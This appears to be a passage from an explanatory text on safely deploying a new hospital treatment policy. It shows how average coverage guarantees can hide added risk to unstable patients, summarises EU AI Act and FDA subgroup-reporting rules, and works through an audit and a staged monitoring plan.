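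Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, avoids part of this difficulty by requiring no substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users. He says a vehicle has to meet this and other minimum conditions, so a good average can't make up for failing one of them.

When the hospital can recognize the group at admission, it often doesn't have to choose between the two positions, because it can use the new policy where it helps and keep the old one for the group the new policy would harm. The positions conflict when nobody can identify the group in advance. The hospital then has to deploy the policy for everyone or for no one, and the choice depends on the argument about averages.

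Coverage can't show whether risk has changed, because it doesn't compare the new policy with the old one. A group could have exactly 90 percent coverage under the new policy and twice as many breaches as before, if its intervals widened to include the resulting returns.

### Subgroups in European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act can require information about a system's performance for specific groups, but it sets no minimum performance for them. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must state its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Reporting only an overall coverage of 90 percent would not meet that last requirement. If a vendor knew that coverage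 dropped to 57 percent for unstable patients, it would be hard to argue that reporting this was inappropriate.

The requirement does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Legislators set these later dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mostly provided more time.

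In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance for relevant subgroups of patients as well as overall. The agency's guidance, whether draft or final, doesn't bind manufacturers.

### One deployment decision

Suppose the new rule chooses between two drugs once, at admission, and the hospital knows the probabilities with which its doctors chose. The hospital uses rejection sampling to obtain 2,000 logged episodes that follow the new rule. It uses half for calibration and half for an audit, and each half contains 800 stable and 200 unstable patients. The safety limit is a stay of 30 days, and the fallback is the doctors' current practice.

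For simplicity, the model's prediction for each patient is their group's true average stay. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 day for stable patients and 3 days for unstable ones.

| | Stable patients | Unstable patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay under the doctors' practice | 14 days | 28 days |
| Average stay under the new rule | 12 days | 27 days |
| Stays over 30 days under the doctors' practice | almost none | 10% |
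| Stays over 30 days under the new rule | almost none | 16% |
| 90% upper bound, one cutoff for everyone | 13.6 days | 28.6 days |
| Share of stays above that bound | 5% | 29% |
| 90% upper bound, separate cutoffs | 13.3 days | 30.8 days |

The new rule shortens the average stay in both groups. With a single cutoff, both upper bounds are also below 30 days, so a safety gate based on them would apply the new rule to everyone. The hospital could then correctly claim that at most 10 percent of all patients would breach the limit, and the true figure would be about 3 percent. But breaches among unstable patients would rise from 10 to 16 percent.

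The audit can detect this. The hospital should expect about 32 breaches among its 200 unstable audit patients, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 22 percent for their breach rate. The doctors' 10 percent is below that range. With separate cutoffs, the gate itself sends unstable patients to the fallback, because their bound of 30.8 days exceeds the limit.

For every 1,000 patients admitted, keeping unstable patients on the fallback prevents about 12 breaches and adds 200 hospital days. Someone responsible only for bed capacity might accept the breaches. The argument for the fallback is that without it, the extra breaches would all occur in the sicker group, which already has nearly all of them. Still, an unstable patient might reasonably prefer a shorter expected stay with a higher risk of a very long one. The hospital could offer that choice in a trial, with the patient's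 consent.

The hospital may therefore deploy the new rule for patients it labels stable, and the evidence supports two claims about them. Averaged over calibration samples and stable patients, at least 90 percent of stays will be at or below the upper bound. If none of the 800 stable audit patients breached the limit, the breach rate is below 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. The hospital can't claim that the rule keeps the rate of kidney failure at or below 1 in 10,000, because even if no audit patient had kidney failure, the true rate could be as high as 37 in 10,000.

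It can start with 100 stable patients and monitor them as follows:

1. Count the stays above the bound. The hospital should expect about ten. If there are 18 or more, it should stop using the bound and recalibrate, since a true miss rate of 10 percent would produce that many only about 1 percent of the time.
2. Count breaches separately. One stay over 30 days calls for a review of the case, and two call for a pause. If the true breach rate is 0.4 percent or less, two or more breaches will occur at most about 6 percent of the time.
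3. Test kidney function every day, and suspend the rule after any case of kidney failure that the doctors can't attribute to something else. The return is only known at discharge, which is too late to prevent this harm.
4. Check how the staff decide who is stable. The guarantee covers the patients they label as stable, including those they label wrongly at the usual rate. If a new laboratory test or a new team changes the labels, the hospital has to calibrate and audit again.
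5. Keep counting breaches among unstable patients. They don't receive the new rule, but they could still be worse off if, for example, the staff who monitor stable patients have less time for them.

These thresholds apply to a single check after 100 patients, and more frequent checks need stricter ones. If the first stage goes well, the hospital can extend the rule to all patients it labels stable. If the hospital changes the dosing rule or the prediction model, it has to start the process again, because the calibration episodes no longer represent the policy in use.
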